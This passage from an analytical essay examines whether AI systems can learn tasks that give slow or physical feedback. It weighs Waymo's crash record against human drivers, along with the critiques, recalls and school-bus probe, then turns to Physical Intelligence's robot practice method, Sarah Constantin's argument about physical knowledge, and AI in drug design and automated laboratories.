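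A more direct test would change one condition and hold the rest constant. Researchers could have the same model translate several programs with the same budget and supervision, once with the existing tests and once without them. They could then compare the results using hidden tests. They could also have agents on freelance projects show each draft to a client, who would reply after a minute in some cases and after a week in others. If the longer delay didn't affect the quality of the freelance work but removing the tests made the translations much worse, the lack of a checker would matter more than the delay, at least for a model that has already finished training.

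## Driving, robots and laboratory science

Cars, robot arms and chemistry experiments run in real time, and mistakes can injure people or ruin equipment. Self-driving taxis have one of the best safety records of any AI system that acts in the real world, even though these constraints should make driving hard to learn by trial and error.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat in several American cities. By the end of June 2026, the taxis had driven 271.3 million miles this way. Waymo compares their number of crashes with the estimated number for human drivers over the same distance.

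| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

That is about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death instead of an expected 58, and about 180 injury crashes instead of about 1,020. The counts include crashes that other drivers caused.

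The human rates come from police reports and mileage estimates for the same areas. They exclude freeways and give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. About 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%, so the adjustment explains only a small part of the difference.

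The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo and human drivers, using about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of 736 crashes involving self-driving vehicles. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, since companies have to report scrapes that most drivers would ignore. Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers (95% interval 60–75%). The judgements are subjective, and the mileage figures come from Waymo. Teoh and Kidd have also co-written guidelines for such studies with Waymo researchers, so the analysis isn't completely independent of the company.

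The results vary more by city. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and the rate in Austin was 4% higher than for people, based on few crashes. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. The two figures cover different crashes, but the choice of human drivers for comparison probably matters too. Teoh and colleagues used drivers from the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's method gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars operate and where people crash more often.

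A third approach compares the kinds of crash that happen, without using mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the results are consistent with earlier studies of crash rates, which found especially large reductions at intersections. But this approach can't show how often the cars crash.

### Objections to the comparison

In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Zipper (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, without being directly responsible for either. One researcher he interviewed pointed out that this is a higher rate than the American average of about one death per 80 million miles. But at the average rate, we would expect about 1.6 deaths in 127 million miles, with a 47% chance of two or more, so the two crashes are almost no evidence of whether Waymo's cars are more or less deadly than human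 drivers. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated that a clear comparison would need around 2 billion miles. Waymo agrees that it doesn't yet have enough miles to judge fatal crashes separately.

Other critics object that Waymo's cars drive in easy conditions. The cars have mostly used streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less, and The New Republic's *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* notes that they have largely avoided snowstorms and hurricanes. In the IIHS data, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo's weighting by district partly corrects for this, but it can't show how the cars would perform in a blizzard.

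Waymo's cars also carry no passenger for about half of their miles in California, so a crash has fewer people to injure. This probably makes the reduction in injuries look somewhat larger than it is, but it can't explain the similar fall in airbag deployments, because Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

Remote staff make it harder to tell how much of the success comes from the learned policy. Waymo says these staff give the car extra information in unusual situations. Critics quoted by Zipper want to know how often the staff step in and how many cars each person oversees. The answers matter less to pedestrians, who benefit either way, than to anyone assessing what a trained system can do alone.

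The comparison is also with average drivers, some of whom are drunk or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues consider this a legitimate baseline, but point out that beating it doesn't make a car "safe". A sober, attentive driver would be a harder standard, but nobody has good figures for how many miles such people drive.

Henry Liu, who directs the University of Michigan's transport technology centre, told Zipper that he hadn't seen unbiased analysis and researchers lacked the raw data. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replied that anyone can download the crash data, and that outside reviewers have checked how Waymo classifies crashes and occasionally found errors. The IIHS study has since provided some of the outside analysis Liu wanted. There is strong evidence that Waymos have fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the streets where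 Waymo operates.

### Why driving was easier to train

A driver faces many situations but has few possible actions in each. The car can steer, accelerate, brake and signal, and a program can generate hundreds of possible paths for the next few seconds. The program can use physics to predict fairly well where each path will take the car. Other road users are less predictable, but they too can move in only a few ways. Driving therefore comes much closer to a legible search space than running a shop does.

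Driving also gives feedback within seconds. Crashes are rare, but a developer can score hard braking, drifting out of a lane or passing too close to a cyclist. These stand-in rewards are better than a shop's first-month sales, because the physical link between a narrow gap and a collision doesn't change when the policy learns to score well. A car could still avoid narrow gaps by staying still, so the score has to include progress towards the destination.

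A model can learn from recorded drives by imitating what a competent driver did in each situation, and a simulator can then let a new policy practise in the same scenes. The simulator needs road users who react, because if the new policy brakes earlier than the original driver did, a car behind that only replays the recording will carry on as before and hit the policy's car. The simulator can get these reactions wrong, as simulated customers do.

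Simulation also lets developers replay crashes that they couldn't repeat on a road. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own system. In the company's simulations, the system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

A car in difficulty can usually slow down and stop, an option that a shop losing money doesn't have. But stopping isn't always safe. In October 2023, another driver knocked a pedestrian under a taxi run by Cruise, a rival of Waymo that has since closed. The taxi then drove 20 feet to pull over at the kerb, with the pedestrian trapped beneath it. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped where they were and blocked major intersections. Cars in a fleet share the same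 policy, so they can make the same mistake all over a city at once.

Waymo also limited its mistakes by expanding slowly. The project began at Google in 2009 and opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020, in San Francisco in 2022 and in Los Angeles in 2023. Its driverless mileage in Phoenix rose from 74,000 in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024. Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that Waymo had aimed for freeways from the start but didn't offer public rides on them until November 2025. Dmitri Dolgov, one of Waymo's chief executives, called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master".

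### Closed lanes and school buses

The freeway service ran on and off for about a year. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars because the software sometimes failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The company had already paused freeway rides to work on the problem. After they resumed, three of its taxis drove into a closed construction zone near Burlingame, and California barred Waymo from its freeways on 11 November. Waymo then stopped freeway rides across the country. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company issued another recall that month while still working on a remedy. Waymo said the closed-lane incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

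Waymo had similar trouble with school buses. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, but some Waymo cars drove past. The company updated the software in late 2025. A year later, the federal safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the violations it knew about had happened after the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

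Feedback on situations like these is slow, even though each mistake is obvious within seconds. Suppose one kind of lane closure occurs once in a million miles. By the earlier formula for rare disasters, a developer would need about 300 closures without a mistake to show that the car mishandles fewer than 1% of them. That would take 300 million miles, more than Waymo has driven. Simulation can supply more closures, but only of the kinds that somebody has recorded or imagined.

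These failures affect a small part of Waymo's driving and are compatible with a falling crash rate. An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crashes per million miles were falling, although its accidents in Los Angeles had tripled in a year as the fleet grew.

Waymo's record is good evidence that developers can train a system for work where some mistakes are permanent. It is much weaker evidence that they can train one to pursue goals whose results take months, because a taxi trip is usually over within an hour and its success doesn't depend on a decision made months earlier. Waymo's managers, rather than its driving policy, make the decisions that do take months to play out, such as which city to enter next and what to charge.

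### A robot that learns from its own practice

Robots that handle objects are harder to train than self-driving cars in one respect, because developers have no equivalent of routine human driving to record. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company that trains models for robots, described one way for robots to learn from practice. Its policy, π\*0.6, takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements for a robot's arms.

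People first demonstrate the task by operating the robot's arms by remote control. The robot then tries the task itself. When it makes a mistake, a person can take over and show it how to recover, which perfect demonstrations don't show. People also mark each attempt as a success or a failure.

The developers use these attempts to train a critic to predict how much longer the robot needs to finish. Suppose it predicts 60 seconds for folding a shirt, and five seconds later it predicts 45. The robot is ten seconds ahead of the first prediction, so the training program labels those movements as good. If the prediction had risen to 70, the program would have labelled them as bad. The developers retrain the policy on all the data with the labels attached, then prompt it to produce good movements. They can repeat the cycle with the improved policy.

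The company tested the method on folding laundry, assembling cardboard boxes and making espresso. On some of the hardest tasks, practice more than doubled the number of successful attempts per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. In one run, the robot made coffee for 13 hours. These are the company's own results, and the tasks suit the method because each attempt takes minutes, a person can see whether it worked, and mistakes such as a badly folded shirt do no lasting harm.

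People still have to reset the scene, for example by crumpling the shirt again or bringing a new box. The company acknowledges that it relies on people for these resets, as well as for corrections and success labels. If each reset takes 30 seconds, a thousand attempts need more than eight hours of human work. A robot could learn to unfold the shirt itself, but some tasks, such as grinding coffee, can't be undone.

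### Constantin's argument about physical knowledge

In *Rethinking AI*, an essay apparently from mid-2024, the writer Sarah Constantin argues that an AI can master the physical world only by interacting with it. She doesn't believe that papers, manuals and diagrams contain enough of the relevant information for an AI to invent something that works on the first try. In her view, for instance, a language model trained only on digital data won't invent molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines built atom by atom.

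She also makes a testable prediction that no future version of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, will replace laboratory experiments. More specifically, she predicts that no drug will enter clinical trials unless researchers have tested it *in vitro* (outside a living body, for example on cells in a dish) before testing it on animals.

The essay revises one she wrote in April 2023, which rested on doubts that machine learning was on track to acquire what makes human or animal intelligence work. By 2024 she expected the industry to build full minds eventually. She had also assumed that nobody would invest heavily in AI-trained robots, because training in simulation had a poor record, training in the real world was expensive, and conventional industrial robots were cheaper. Then the robotics company Figure AI raised $675 million, and another, Skild,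 reportedly raised close to $300 million. She concluded that she had underrated how strongly a large reward selects for people willing to do something difficult and expensive.

Constantin changed her mind about whether companies would pay for physical practice, but she still thought they would have to. Waymo and Physical Intelligence both fit that view. Waymo drove its cars for years before it removed the human driver, and Physical Intelligence's robot became faster and more reliable after it practised on real objects.

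However, her claim that someone must do experiments doesn't mean that the AI must do them, or that it must do many. A model can learn from experiments that other people have written up, and reduce the number of new ones by suggesting which are worth trying. Her argument is therefore strongest against the idea that AI could invent something that works without any testing. It is less useful for judging how much AI could speed up research that includes testing.

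### A drug, an automated laboratory and an enzyme

Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is among the most advanced drugs designed with AI. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico's software helped choose the protein to target and generated molecules that might block it. Chemists then synthesized some of these molecules, and researchers tested them on cells and animals before giving the drug to people.

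In a trial published in 2025, 71 patients took rentosertib or a placebo for 12 weeks, a period that no computation could have shortened. The amount of air that patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the group on the highest daily dose and fell by 20 in the placebo group. These groups had fewer than 20 patients each, so larger trials have to confirm the benefit.

The case agrees with Constantin's prediction but hardly tests it. Regulators expect laboratory evidence before a trial in people, so a company would run laboratory tests even if its software were always right. A better test would be to count how many candidate molecules chemists have to make before they find a good one. If AI keeps lowering that number, recorded knowledge can replace a growing share of the experiments, though a few may always be needed.

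Automated laboratories still run physical experiments but remove much of the human labour. A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes inorganic powders. Software proposes a recipe based on published ones, robots mix and heat the ingredients, and an X-ray measurement shows what formed. If the recipe fails, the software uses the result to choose another. The software has few actions to choose from, results arrive within days at most, and every attempt starts with fresh ingredients, so failed attempts don't need to be undone.

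In 2023 its developers reported that the laboratory had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Most of the successes came from recipes based on the literature, which suggests that published text holds more practical knowledge than Constantin's argument might imply. But outside chemists re-examined the X-ray data and argued that the automated analysis was unreliable and that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. The robots had done real experiments, but running experiments faster doesn't help much if the software misreads the results.

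The newest case is harder to judge. According to Reuters, Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions. A research group in Copenhagen then told The New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

If the group's account is right, people had supplied an important part of the evidence before Claude contributed anything. Claude may still have found something they had missed, which would be useful to any laboratory with more data than it has time to interpret. To find out, researchers would need to compare what the group already knew with what Claude added, and identify which experiments confirmed it. They could also give Claude only the published literature and see whether it proposes the same system.
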